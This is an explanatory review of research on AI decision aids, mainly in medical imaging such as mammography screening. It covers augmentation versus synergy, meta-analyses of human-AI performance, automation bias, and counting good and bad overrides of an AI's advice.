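# Designing AI decision aids that strengthen human judgment

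## What is a decision aid, and when does it strengthen judgment?

An AI decision aid gives a person a prediction, a warning or evidence about a case the person must decide. Doctors use these aids to read scans and weigh diagnoses, and researchers have tested them in fact-checking, court decisions, child protection, hiring and forecasting. Researchers study whether people decide better with the aid than without it, and how long-term use affects their own skill.

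Breast cancer screening is a typical case. A radiologist looks at a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, and has to decide whether to call the woman back for further tests. A model has already analysed the image and given it a score from 1 to 10, where 10 means the highest risk of cancer. The model also marks any suspicious-looking spots. The radiologist can take the score and marks into account or set them aside when deciding.

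Radiologists worked this way in MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the AI's score also determined how many radiologists read each image, with one reading those that scored 1 to 9 and two reading those that scored 10.

An AI tool for breast imaging is a decision aid when the radiologist makes the decision. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, advises that radiologists may accept or overrule the AI's findings without explaining why in their report (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025). By contrast, *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which a system screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease and no specialist checked its readings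 at the point of care. That system may use similar software, but it replaces the decision-maker for the task.

### Counting hits and false alarms

To say that an aid helps, we need a measure of how well someone reads mammograms. In a hypothetical example, one radiologist working without AI reads the mammograms of 1,000 women, 8 of whom have cancer.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
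| Called back | 6 | 15 | 21 |
| Not called back | 2 | 977 | 979 |
| Total | 8 | 992 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of cancers the reader catches, here 6 of 8, or 75%. *Specificity* is the share of healthy women the reader correctly clears, here 977 of 992, or 98.5%. *Prevalence* is how common the disease is in the group, here 8 in 1,000.

The figures are close to real ones. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 73.8% and a specificity of 98.5% for the usual reading by two radiologists in MASAI.

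Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is a poor guide when a disease is this rare. The reader in the table judges 983 of 1,000 women correctly, but a reader who never called anyone back would miss every cancer and still judge 992 correctly.

The chance that a positive result is correct also depends on prevalence. Of the 21 women called back, 6 have cancer, fewer than one in three. If 80 women in 1,000 had cancer, the same reader, with unchanged sensitivity and specificity, would call back about 74, of whom 60 would have it. Researchers often test readers and models on image sets with extra cancers, because ordinary screening contains so few. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, for instance, covers 1,254 cancers among 14,900 examinations, about ten times the rate in the table.

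That Norwegian sample also shows why a risk score is easy to misread. The model gave its top score of 10 to 92.7% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, 40.0% of those found between screening rounds, and 9.1% of the examinations with a negative result. Roughly 45% of the examinations that scored 10 in the sample belonged to women with cancer. At the same rates, and counting the 2 missed cancers as ones found between rounds, about 97 of the 1,000 women in the table would score 10, and about 6 of those 97 (under 7%) would have cancer.

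A model is *calibrated* when its stated probabilities match how often the outcome occurs, so that about 80% of the cases to which it gives 80% turn out positive. A score from 1 to 10 only ranks images and doesn't state a probability. A model that states probabilities can lose its calibration when a clinic with a different prevalence of disease adopts it. Software updates can also change what a score means. In another Norwegian comparison, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, and the older one gave it to 87.1%.

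### Better than whom?

People who say that an aid "works" may have any of three goals in mind, and an aid can meet one while failing another.

*Augmentation* means that the person with the AI does better than the person alone. *Synergy* means that the person with the AI does better than both the person alone and the AI alone; many papers call this complementarity. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, put the two in terms of probabilities. Let *H* be the person's unaided judgment, *A* the AI's output, *F* the final decision and *X* the truth. Augmentation requires

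Pr(*F* = *X*) > Pr(*H* = *X*),

and synergy requires, in addition,

Pr(*F* = *X*) > Pr(*A* = *X*).

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes two experiments that show the difference between augmentation and synergy. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with a model. This was augmentation without synergy, because the model alone was right 73% of the time. In the other, people classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with a model. This was synergy, because the model alone was right only 73% of the time, so the combination did better than either.

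Which goal matters depends on the alternative. If law, ethics or safety rules out leaving the decision to a machine, augmentation is a sensible target because the person will be deciding anyway. If the machine could do the job alone, a person-AI pair that performs worse than the machine needs some other justification. This distinction matters in practice because, on average across the experiments in Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026, *AutoAnalysis*), people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

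In the MASAI mammography trial, AI support raised sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5%, left specificity at 98.5%, and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. This is strong evidence of augmentation, especially because the comparison group had two radiologists read every image. The trial provides no evidence about synergy, because no group of women had the AI as their only reader. It also does not establish that AI support reduces the number of cancers that surface between screening rounds. Gommers and colleagues counted 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, but the confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, which makes a large increase unlikely but leaves open whether there was any decrease.

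Synergy has its own weaknesses as a standard. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that it is purely relative, so an unskilled person and a bad model can achieve it by doing slightly better together while still performing badly. Synergy also doesn't account for time and other resources. A hospital might reasonably decline to use a pair that has synergy if it gains only half a percentage point by doubling the time spent on every case. An average over all patients can also hide a group for whom the pair does worse.

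The third goal is to keep the person able to judge unaided. Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, argue that evaluations should measure changes in human capability as well as the quality of today's decisions. This matters because measured augmentation, the gap between aided and unaided performance, can grow when unaided performance gets worse. Suppose the radiologist in the table finds 6 of 8 cancers alone and 7 with an aid, and some years later finds 5 alone and still 7 with the aid. Measured augmentation has doubled, from one extra cancer to two, but no patient is better off and the radiologist would now do worse when the software is down. A hospital that tracked only the gap would mistake this for progress. One before-and-after study of colonoscopy in Sánchez's review suggests that such a decline in unaided skill can happen.

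### Three ways to arrange the work

An aid can reach the person in several ways, and three basic arrangements recur throughout the research.

The most common design shows the AI's output alongside the case from the start, as in MASAI. The radiologist sees the image, the AI's score and its marks, and forms one judgment from all of them.

In *human-first reading*, the person records a judgment before seeing the AI's output and may then revise it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a similar method used in ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI counted as a third reader. If its risk score passed a set threshold, the image went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it.

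In *selective automation*, the AI decides some cases alone and passes the rest to people. MASAI did not do this, because at least one radiologist read every image. A German study of more than a million mammograms tested a version called decision referral. Schiaffino and colleagues report that the model alone was less accurate than unaided radiologists, but that dividing the cases between the model and radiologists gave better results than unaided radiologists did, with less reading.

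These differences are large enough to make an average misleading. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean study into a detection ratio of 1.13, but advises against using the figure because the three trials addressed different questions.

In any arrangement, the person can make two opposite errors. *Automation bias* is following a machine's wrong advice even though the person's own evidence pointed to the right answer, or could have. *Under-reliance* is giving correct machine advice too little weight. *Appropriate reliance* is following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

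General trust in a decision aid is not enough for appropriate reliance. A radiologist who follows every score will never under-rely on the model but will repeat all its mistakes, while one who ignores every score will avoid those mistakes but get no help when the model is right. To rely on it appropriately, the radiologist must judge which scores to follow before anyone knows the correct diagnosis. Ferrario and colleagues criticize synergy on the same grounds, because researchers can compute it only once they have the true diagnoses.

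These errors are also hard for an observer to detect. Campagner and colleagues classify each case by whether the person's first judgment, the AI's output and the final decision were right or wrong, which gives eight patterns. Automation bias corresponds to the pattern in which the first judgment is right but the AI's output and the final decision are wrong. Finding this pattern requires a record of the first judgment. If a radiologist sees a low score together with the image and then misses a tumour, nobody can tell whether the radiologist would have missed it without the score. Human-first reading is therefore useful for measuring these errors, whatever its effect on accuracy.

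### Meehl's formula and the broken leg

Psychologists were arguing about experts and prediction rules long before machine learning. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl compared two ways of making a forecast about a person. In the clinical method, an expert weighs the information in their head, while in the statistical method, a clerk puts a few facts into a formula or looks them up in a table.

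Meehl found 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly one chose them. According to the passages Pollock collected in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the formula did about as well as the expert or better in all but one. Nearly all the studies tested predictions of success in education or training, return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis. Meehl thought it too early to generalise beyond these outcomes. A preface to a later edition cites a review of 136 studies, at most 5% of which favoured the expert.

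An early study by Melton closely anticipates the modern experiments. Melton asked 14 counsellors to predict the first-year grades of 543 students and compared their predictions with those of a formula. The formula used only an aptitude test score and high school rank. The counsellors had both of these, plus further tests, a personal questionnaire and an interview of up to an hour. Eleven counsellors were less accurate than the formula, and the other three were not significantly more accurate. Counsellors who saw the formula's prediction before making their own still tended to do worse than the formula, though this result was only borderline significant. However, weaker counsellors who had the formula's predictions caught up with the better ones. In today's terms, the formula augmented the weaker counsellors, but there was no sign of synergy.

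Meehl allowed for an exception. If a formula predicts that a man will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but you learn that he has just broken his leg, you should disregard the formula. The broken leg is decisive, and the formula leaves it out because it comes up so rarely. A radiologist would be in the same position if she knew that a suspicious shadow was a scar from an old operation and the model had only the image.

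The broken leg remains the best short argument for keeping a person in the decision. But the formal version by Campagner and colleagues requires only that the person is sometimes right when the algorithm is wrong, which does not mean that people can recognise such cases. Someone who sees a broken leg in one case in ten, when there is only one in a thousand, will overrule the formula mostly when it is right.

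### Bainbridge's ironies

Under Meehl's exception, the person has a rare and difficult job. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, asked what happens to people with such a job. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, and sometimes about aircraft cockpits, where machines had taken over routine control and an operator stood by in case something went wrong.

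Bainbridge argued that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. That includes the hardest moments, when the process is behaving strangely and someone has to take over. But manual skill fades without use, and so does the knowledge needed to diagnose a fault, which people build up by acting and seeing what happens. A formerly expert operator who has spent years watching a screen may therefore be a beginner again when they have to take over. Bainbridge also warned that the skills of the first generation of operators would mask the problem, because they had learned the work by hand and later operators would not.

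Watching is no easier, because after about half an hour even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a display where almost nothing happens. Making them keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a plant installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough, the operator has no clear basis for rejecting its decisions and, in Bainbridge's words, "has been given an impossible task".

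Bainbridge's argument applies best to selective automation, where the AI handles the easy cases and people get the rest. It applies less to a radiologist who still reads every image, and so gets more practice than a plant operator who only watches. But Bainbridge also had doubts about computer advice, because an operator who follows instructions reacts more slowly than one who worked out the steps, and gets no practice in thinking the problem through. Bainbridge also cites an experiment in which computer support made results worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

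Bainbridge recommended that operators practice by taking manual control for a short period in every shift. If a plant's managers found this laughable, they should pay for simulator training instead. Operators of the most reliable systems might need the most practice, because they would so seldom have to step in.

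## Do people working with AI do better than the person or the AI alone?

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, provide most of the evidence that people with AI do better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the person alone or the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported results for people alone, the AI alone and people with the AI. Of the 5,126 papers the search returned, 74 qualified. These papers described 106 experiments, many of which tested several versions of an aid, so there were 370 comparisons.

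The experiments scored performance in different ways, including accuracy, error and quality. To average them, the researchers converted each result to Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of the spread between individuals:

*g* = *J* × (*M*₁ − *M*₀) / *s*

Here *M*₁ is the average score of people with AI, and *M*₀ is the average score of the baseline, such as people alone. The standard deviation *s* measures how much individual scores vary, and *J* is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for the overestimation of effects in small experiments. Suppose radiologists working alone read 70% of images correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A *g* of 0.5 would then mean that they read roughly 75% correctly with the AI. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

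On average, people did better with AI than alone (pooled *g* = 0.64, 95% CI 0.53 to 0.74). For the radiologists in the example, that would be a rise from 70% to about 76%. But people with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07), so the experiments show augmentation on average, but not synergy.

The augmentation figure of 0.64 may be too high. Vaccaro and colleagues found that smaller experiments tended to report more augmentation, which can happen when researchers leave disappointing results unpublished. The synergy figure may be a little too low, because its baseline is the higher of two measured averages, and picking the higher of two noisy averages tends to overstate the baseline.

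Vaccaro and colleagues concluded that, on the measures studied, using either a person or an AI alone would have been better than combining them. This is true only for someone who knows which is better. The AI was better in 249 of the 370 comparisons and the person in 121. Across all 370, the pair outperformed the AI alone (*g* = 0.30), although the confidence interval (−0.03 to 0.62) includes zero. A hospital that has never compared its doctors with the model might therefore do reasonably well by pairing them.

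### When the pair gains and when it loses

The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI performed better alone. The table gives the pooled *g* for the main groups of comparisons in the analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues.

| Comparisons | Number | Pair against the better of the two | Pair against the person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | 0.64 |
| Person better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
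| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | 0.74 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | 0.65 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | 0.52 |

(When the person is better alone, the last two columns describe the same comparison. The gap between 0.46 and 0.40 comes from the statistical model, and both figures are 0.39 when the researchers analyse those 121 comparisons separately.)

When the AI was better than the people using it, they gained the most from its help but still did much worse than the AI alone. The gain is unsurprising because, as Steyvers and Kumar (2024) point out in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a person with a more accurate AI can improve simply by following its advice every time. People fall short of the AI because they sometimes reject its advice and are wrong too often when they do.

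When the person was better than the AI, the pair usually did better than either alone. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. It may also matter that a very accurate AI leaves few mistakes for anyone to correct.

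Results also differed by type of task, and the difference was statistically significant. In a decision task, people choose from a set of options or give a number, while in a creation task they produce something open-ended, such as a text. Creation tasks showed an average gain, but it was not significant (interval from −0.09 to 0.48). Decision aids are used almost entirely for decision tasks, which showed an average loss.

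Two popular design features, explaining the AI's output and displaying its confidence, made no significant difference to synergy. Synergy averaged −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without them. It averaged −0.12 with confidence displays and −0.29 without them. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers give these features less attention. That may go too far, because an average over many kinds of explanation could hide some that help and others that harm.

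### Fake reviews and birds

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate their hypothesis with two examples from the same experiment. People working with the AI did worse than the AI alone on the hotel reviews, but better than either the person or the AI alone on the bird pictures. The details of the experiment make the hypothesis look less certain.

For *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) recruited 225 online workers, who each labelled 30 hotel reviews, bird pictures or satellite images. One group worked alone, a second saw an AI's answers, and a third saw the answers and warnings about the kinds of item the AI did badly on.

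The researchers simulated the AI, which let them control its mistakes. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items but only 3 of 10 items from two difficult groups. Its overall accuracy was 73%, although the researchers told participants it was 90%.

On the hotel reviews, people with the AI and its warnings were right 69% of the time, but would have been right 73% of the time if they had copied every AI answer. The improvement came mainly from ordinary reviews, where people followed the AI more. The warnings did not significantly improve accuracy on the difficult reviews, which were very short or had more than three exclamation marks.

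Yet the warnings gave participants enough information to achieve synergy. A review is either truthful or fake, so if the AI is right about only 20% of a certain kind of review, choosing the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who followed the AI on the ordinary reviews and reversed its answers on the difficult ones would have got 26 of 30 right, or 87%, without any skill at spotting fakes. The researchers had told participants when to distrust the AI, but the participants did not make full use of that information.

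In the bird task, the AI often confused two kinds of woodpecker that people could tell apart. People who saw its answers without a warning did worse on these woodpeckers than people with no AI, but people who saw the warning did not. The warning appears to have let them use a skill they already had.

The results for satellite images fit the hypothesis less well. People alone were right about 90% of the time, and their lead over the AI was larger than it was for birds, yet neither form of AI help significantly improved their overall accuracy. Being better than the AI is evidently not enough for synergy. However, with about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small gain.

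### What the average leaves out

An average of −0.23 is a poor guide to how any particular aid will perform, because results varied widely. *I*², the usual measure of this, was 97.7% for synergy, so sampling error accounts for only about 2% of the variation between results. In decision tasks scored by accuracy, the person and AI together did better than either alone in 140 of 315 comparisons (44%). Some of those results will be due to chance, but synergy is clearly not rare.

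The models were also old by today's standards. Synergy averaged −0.59 with simple statistical models and −0.02 with deep learning, which is used in modern image analysis. It also rose with the year of publication, from −0.56 in 2020 to 0.11 in 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues saw this as a possible sign of progress, though the tasks and participants also differed between years.

Average accuracy may be the wrong measure. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a referee of an earlier draft of Vaccaro and colleagues' paper argued that institutions keep people in high-stakes decisions because they fear rare errors in unusual cases, which barely affect average accuracy. Suppose a model makes fewer mistakes than a doctor but occasionally misses an obvious emergency. A doctor who catches those emergencies may be worth having even if they lower the overall score by overruling the model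 elsewhere. Vaccaro and colleagues accept this in their final paper and recommend measures that account for how serious each kind of error is. The argument still depends on people catching the rare errors, and average scores cannot show whether they do.

### Can people learn when to trust the AI?

Most of the experiments gave participants little chance to learn how good the AI was. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, recorded how the same 74 studies were designed. In a typical study, people judged 30 cases in a single session, without practice, and never found out which answers were right. All 370 comparisons came from laboratory or online settings.

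Only 10 of the 74 studies gave *outcome feedback*, meaning that participants learned the correct answer, usually after every case. These 10 studies supplied 98 of the 370 comparisons. Berger and colleagues estimated synergy with and without feedback, using a model that allows for publication bias. The table gives Hedges' *g* with 95% credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals.

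| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Only those with AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Explanations without feedback were associated with a clear loss, while explanations with feedback were associated with a gain. In comparisons without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can check them against the truth. This is plausible because someone who never learns whether the AI was right can judge it only by how convincing its explanations are. After seeing the correct answers to 50 cases, the same person might notice that the AI's explanations are just as convincing when it is wrong.

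The evidence for this is thin, however. The intervals for both estimates with feedback include zero. Feedback made an estimated difference of 0.34 across all comparisons (−0.01 to 0.69) and 0.60 across those with explanations (0 to 0.94). The gain in the bottom right of the table comes from 24 comparisons, and only four of the ten feedback studies tested explanations.

No study randomly assigned people to receive feedback or go without it, so the studies with feedback may have had more synergy for another reason, such as an easier task. Berger and colleagues added the factors from the original meta-analysis to their model one at a time, and the direction of the results stayed the same. That makes some alternative explanations less likely, but only an experiment that varies feedback could establish whether feedback itself increases synergy.

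Berger and colleagues also looked at three studies with data on every case. Participants learned to follow a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals about it. Most studies report only an average over all cases, which may hide this kind of improvement and understate what practised users can do.

Good feedback is hard to get in many jobs where people use decision aids. If a radiologist calls a healthy woman back, further tests usually reveal the mistake within weeks. A missed cancer may not be found until the next screening round, and the radiologist who read the image may never hear about it. Radiologists would therefore learn more about their false alarms than about their misses. Berger and colleagues caution that late or noisy feedback obstructs learning.

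### Have newer models changed the result?

The 2024 meta-analysis barely covers generative AI, which includes chatbots built on large language models. *AutoAnalysis*, the October 2026 follow-up by Vaccaro and colleagues, covers only generative AI. AI agents find the papers, extract the data and repeat the process as new studies appear. The October version draws on 420 papers and 1,955 comparisons, and has almost no overlap with the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis.

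The overall result was much the same. Augmentation was 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), and synergy was −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so there is far less evidence for the synergy figure. Without the most unusual experiments, synergy was −0.20, which is still a loss. The apparent progress between 2020 and 2023 has not led to lasting synergy, at least in the published experiments. The review includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it lags behind the newest models.

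One finding did change in the newer set, where people gained more over working alone when the AI gave explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ in other ways. The automation also adds uncertainty. When a second AI agent rechecked samples of 30 papers, it agreed with 90% of the first decisions about which abstracts to keep and 83% of those about which full papers to include. It found no errors in the extracted numbers.

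In *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed 52 clinical studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that a clinician working with AI rarely does better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. Clinicians also gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they made an initial judgment first.

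In cancer imaging, the evidence that clinicians do better with AI than without it is less firm than the averages suggest. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pools 23 studies comparing the two. The overall difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, although sensitivity was 79% with AI and 66% without it, and specificity was 87% with AI and 82% without it.

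The pooled evidence on doctors using language models is too sparse to support firm conclusions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten eligible studies up to June 2025. Two of them measured diagnostic or interpretive accuracy. Together they suggest that clinicians with a model were right 1.59 times as often as those without, but the confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 32.74, so the model could have made them much less accurate or much more accurate. Two studies that used broader scores for diagnosis and management showed a gain of about 5 percentage points. In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians using it did not always outperform it.

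*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes one exception, a randomised trial in which students with a language model diagnosed more accurately than both unaided students and the model alone. The trial shows synergy with a recent kind of AI, but because the participants were still in training, it does not show that experienced rheumatologists would add as much.

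Many medical studies cannot show whether people working with AI do better than the AI alone, because they never test the AI by itself. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found 67 on diagnosis that compared people with and without AI. Only 36 of these also reported the AI's performance alone. About 86% of all 140 studies reported positive results, but "positive" could mean greater efficiency or user acceptance as well as better decisions. A hospital that reads only these headline results could conclude that its doctors improve on the AI, even though many of the studies did not report how the AI did alone.

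### Dividing the work

In nearly all the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis, the AI and the person each judged the whole case. Only three experiments gave them separate parts of the work, and their average synergy of 0.22 has an interval from −0.42 to 0.87. Vaccaro and colleagues describe all three:

- Physical therapists gave an AI feedback on the features it had used to analyse a patient, and the AI then made the assessment. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 75% for therapists alone and 87% for the AI without their feedback.
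- A model classified an image itself when it was more confident than it expected a person to be, and passed on the rest. Together they were right 84% of the time, against 67% for people and 75% for the model.
- A model drafted summaries of online posts and people edited them. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, below the 5.8 for summaries that people wrote themselves.

The larger set in *AutoAnalysis* gives some support to this approach. Vaccaro and colleagues found more augmentation and more synergy in experiments with some division of labour. They did not correct for the number of factors they tested, so this finding too needs testing in further experiments. The summary-writing case also shows that dividing the work can give part of a task to the wrong partner.

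A formula can also combine separate judgments from people and AI. According to Berger and colleagues, synergy is well documented with this method. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that groups of several people and several AIs gave the most reliable diagnoses, because people and AIs made different mistakes. That study used written case descriptions rather than real patients. Still, if combining separate judgments this way produces synergy, at least some of the losses in the other experiments probably come from how people use the AI's advice, rather than from people and AI having nothing useful to add to each other's judgments.

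Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, offer a framework for deciding who should do what. They divide a team's thinking into reasoning, memory and attention:

- *Reasoning:* the AI checks for inconsistencies and raises objections, while people set the goals, weigh competing values and take responsibility.
- *Memory:* the AI retrieves records and past cases, while people check that these are accurate and current, and add what they know from experience.
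- *Attention:* the AI monitors large amounts of information and raises alerts, while people deal with the ambiguous cases.

Teams also need rules for coordinating these jobs, including when a person should defer to the AI or overrule it. In breast screening, for example, an AI might find a woman's earlier mammograms and point out what has changed, leaving the radiologist to decide whether to call her back. Gonzalez and colleagues also recommend continuous training and evaluation.

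The framework synthesizes earlier research and includes no experiment showing that teams built this way do better. Some of its assignments may also become outdated, since they depend on what people and AI are each good at now. Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that badly designed alerts can make people complacent or tired of responding. Bainbridge gave a similar warning about operators who mostly monitor a system.

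Their definition of complementarity is stricter than the one in the meta-analyses, because it requires people and AI together to do better than either a team of people or a team of AIs could. The 2024 meta-analysis used individual people as its human baseline, but a clinic that can afford a second opinion could ask another doctor, as Swedish screening programmes did before MASAI, or run a second model.

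## What must be true for the pair to beat both of its members?

For the pair to beat both of its members, the person and the AI generally have to make different mistakes, and the final decision has to follow whichever of them is right. Campagner and colleagues turned this idea into conditions that a hospital can check by counting cases.

Each of their eight patterns has a three-digit code for the person's first judgment, the AI's output and the final decision, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. In a 101 case, for example, the person was right, the AI was wrong, and the person kept the right answer.

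The table counts the patterns in two of the analysed experiments. In one, radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans. In the other, medical professionals used endoscopy to rate the activity of ulcerative colitis, an inflammation of the bowel. Both experiments used human-first reading.

| Code | Person | AI | Final decision | Knee MRI | Colitis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | right | right | right | 947 | 2,933 |
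| 110 | right | right | wrong | 11 | 15 |
| 101 | right | wrong | right | 202 | 494 |
| 100 | right | wrong | wrong | 21 | 141 |
| 011 | wrong | right | right | 46 | 174 |
| 010 | wrong | right | wrong | 238 | 345 |
| 001 | wrong | wrong | right | 1 | 52 |
| 000 | wrong | wrong | wrong | 82 | 182 |
| Total | | | | 1,548 | 4,336 |

### Good overrides and bad ones

To find the pair's lead over the AI, take the cases where only the final decision was right and subtract those where only the AI was right. Cases where both were right, or both wrong, cancel out. The same subtraction works for the person. With *H* for the person's first judgment, *A* for the AI's output, *F* for the final decision and *X* for the truth, this gives

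Pr(*F* = *X*) − Pr(*A* = *X*) = [Pr(101) − Pr(010)] + [Pr(001) − Pr(110)]

Pr(*F* = *X*) − Pr(*H* = *X*) = [Pr(011) − Pr(100)] + [Pr(001) − Pr(110)]

The last bracket is the same in both lines. It covers cases where the person and the AI gave the same answer and the person then chose another. Campagner and colleagues use the name *agreement* for the condition that this never happens, so that a shared answer always becomes the final decision. Under agreement the last bracket is zero, and the pair beats both of its members exactly when two conditions hold:

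- *Human correction*, Pr(101) > Pr(010). When the person overrules the AI, the AI is more often wrong than right.
- *Algorithmic correction*, Pr(011) > Pr(100). When the person gives way to the AI, the person's first judgment is more often wrong than right.

This is their Theorem 1, and the two equations are the whole proof. Human correction also restates Meehl's broken-leg case as a count, since it requires people to find more real exceptions than imaginary ones.

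If the AI is more accurate than the person, human correction is enough for the pair to beat both, because it makes the pair more accurate than the AI. If the person is more accurate, algorithmic correction is enough for the same reason.

The theorem only tallies outcomes, so it cannot predict whether a new aid will produce synergy, but it can show where a loss came from. For example, a hospital whose doctors score below their AI can count how many of their overrides were good and how many were bad.

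A doctor can accept most of an AI's good advice, reject most of its bad advice, and still be right less often than the AI alone. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, only the AI is right at first in 200 and only the doctor is right at first in 50. The doctor accepts the AI's advice in 120 of the 200 and rejects it in 40 of the 50. That makes 80 bad overrides and 40 good ones, so the pair gets 40 fewer cases right than the AI would alone.

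### Knee scans and colitis

The knee radiologists were right 76% of the time alone, and the AI 80%. When the two disagreed, the radiologists overrode the AI correctly 202 times and wrongly 238 times, which left them 36 correct answers behind it. They fell another 10 behind by abandoning 12 answers they had shared with the AI, 11 of which were right. Together they were right 77% of the time, slightly better than the radiologists alone but worse than the AI.

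At least one of the two, the radiologist or the AI, was right in 95% of the cases, so together they could have done much better. They fell short because the radiologists sometimes chose wrongly between their own judgment and the AI's.

In the colitis experiment, people made 494 good overrides and 345 bad ones. The pair was 84% accurate, compared with 80% for the AI alone and 83% for the person alone. Because people were more accurate than the AI, it was harder for them to gain from switching to its answer than from overriding it. They still gained slightly from switching, with 174 good switches and 141 bad ones.

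The pair got 70 more cases right than people did alone. More than half of that gain, a net 37 cases, came from cases where the person and the AI had both started out wrong or both started out right. People corrected 52 shared errors and spoiled 15 shared right answers. Theorem 1 doesn't cover these changes, because the agreement condition failed, but the two equations still do. Ferrario and colleagues point out that an exchange between a person and an AI can lead to an answer that neither proposed at first. Some of the colitis gain may have come about this way, or people may simply have looked again.

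### Is there a dominance trap?

Campagner and colleagues analysed seven clinical data sets and found synergy in three. The table codes each case by whether the person's first judgment, the AI's advice and the final decision were right (1) or wrong (0), so a good override is 101 and a bad one is 010.

| Task | AI system | Person | AI | Pair | Good overrides | Bad overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
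| Knee MRI | simulated | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | simulated | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Bleeding in the gut | simulated | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Small bowel lesions | simulated | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Colitis | simulated | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Spinal X-rays | real | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Growths in the colon | real | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

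The AI outperformed the person in all four failures, and the person outperformed the AI in all three successes. Algorithmic correction held in all seven cases, so the failures lacked human correction. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI can suppress the human interventions that synergy depends on.

The pattern is real, but their counts suggest that people rejected too much good advice, not that they were reluctant to intervene. In the four failures, people kept their first judgment in 68% to 87% of disagreements with the AI, and they rejected correct advice more often than they accepted it. The knee radiologists, for instance, accepted it in only 46 of the 284 cases where they were initially wrong and the AI was right.

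A strong AI is also hard to correct for an arithmetical reason. The further ahead of the person the AI is, the more often it will be right when they disagree, so each override is less likely to be right. In the bleeding task, only the AI was right at first in 1,025 cases, and only the person was right in 485. Even someone who never gave up a right answer would have had to accept the AI's correct advice more than half the time to beat the AI, but people accepted it 37% of the time.

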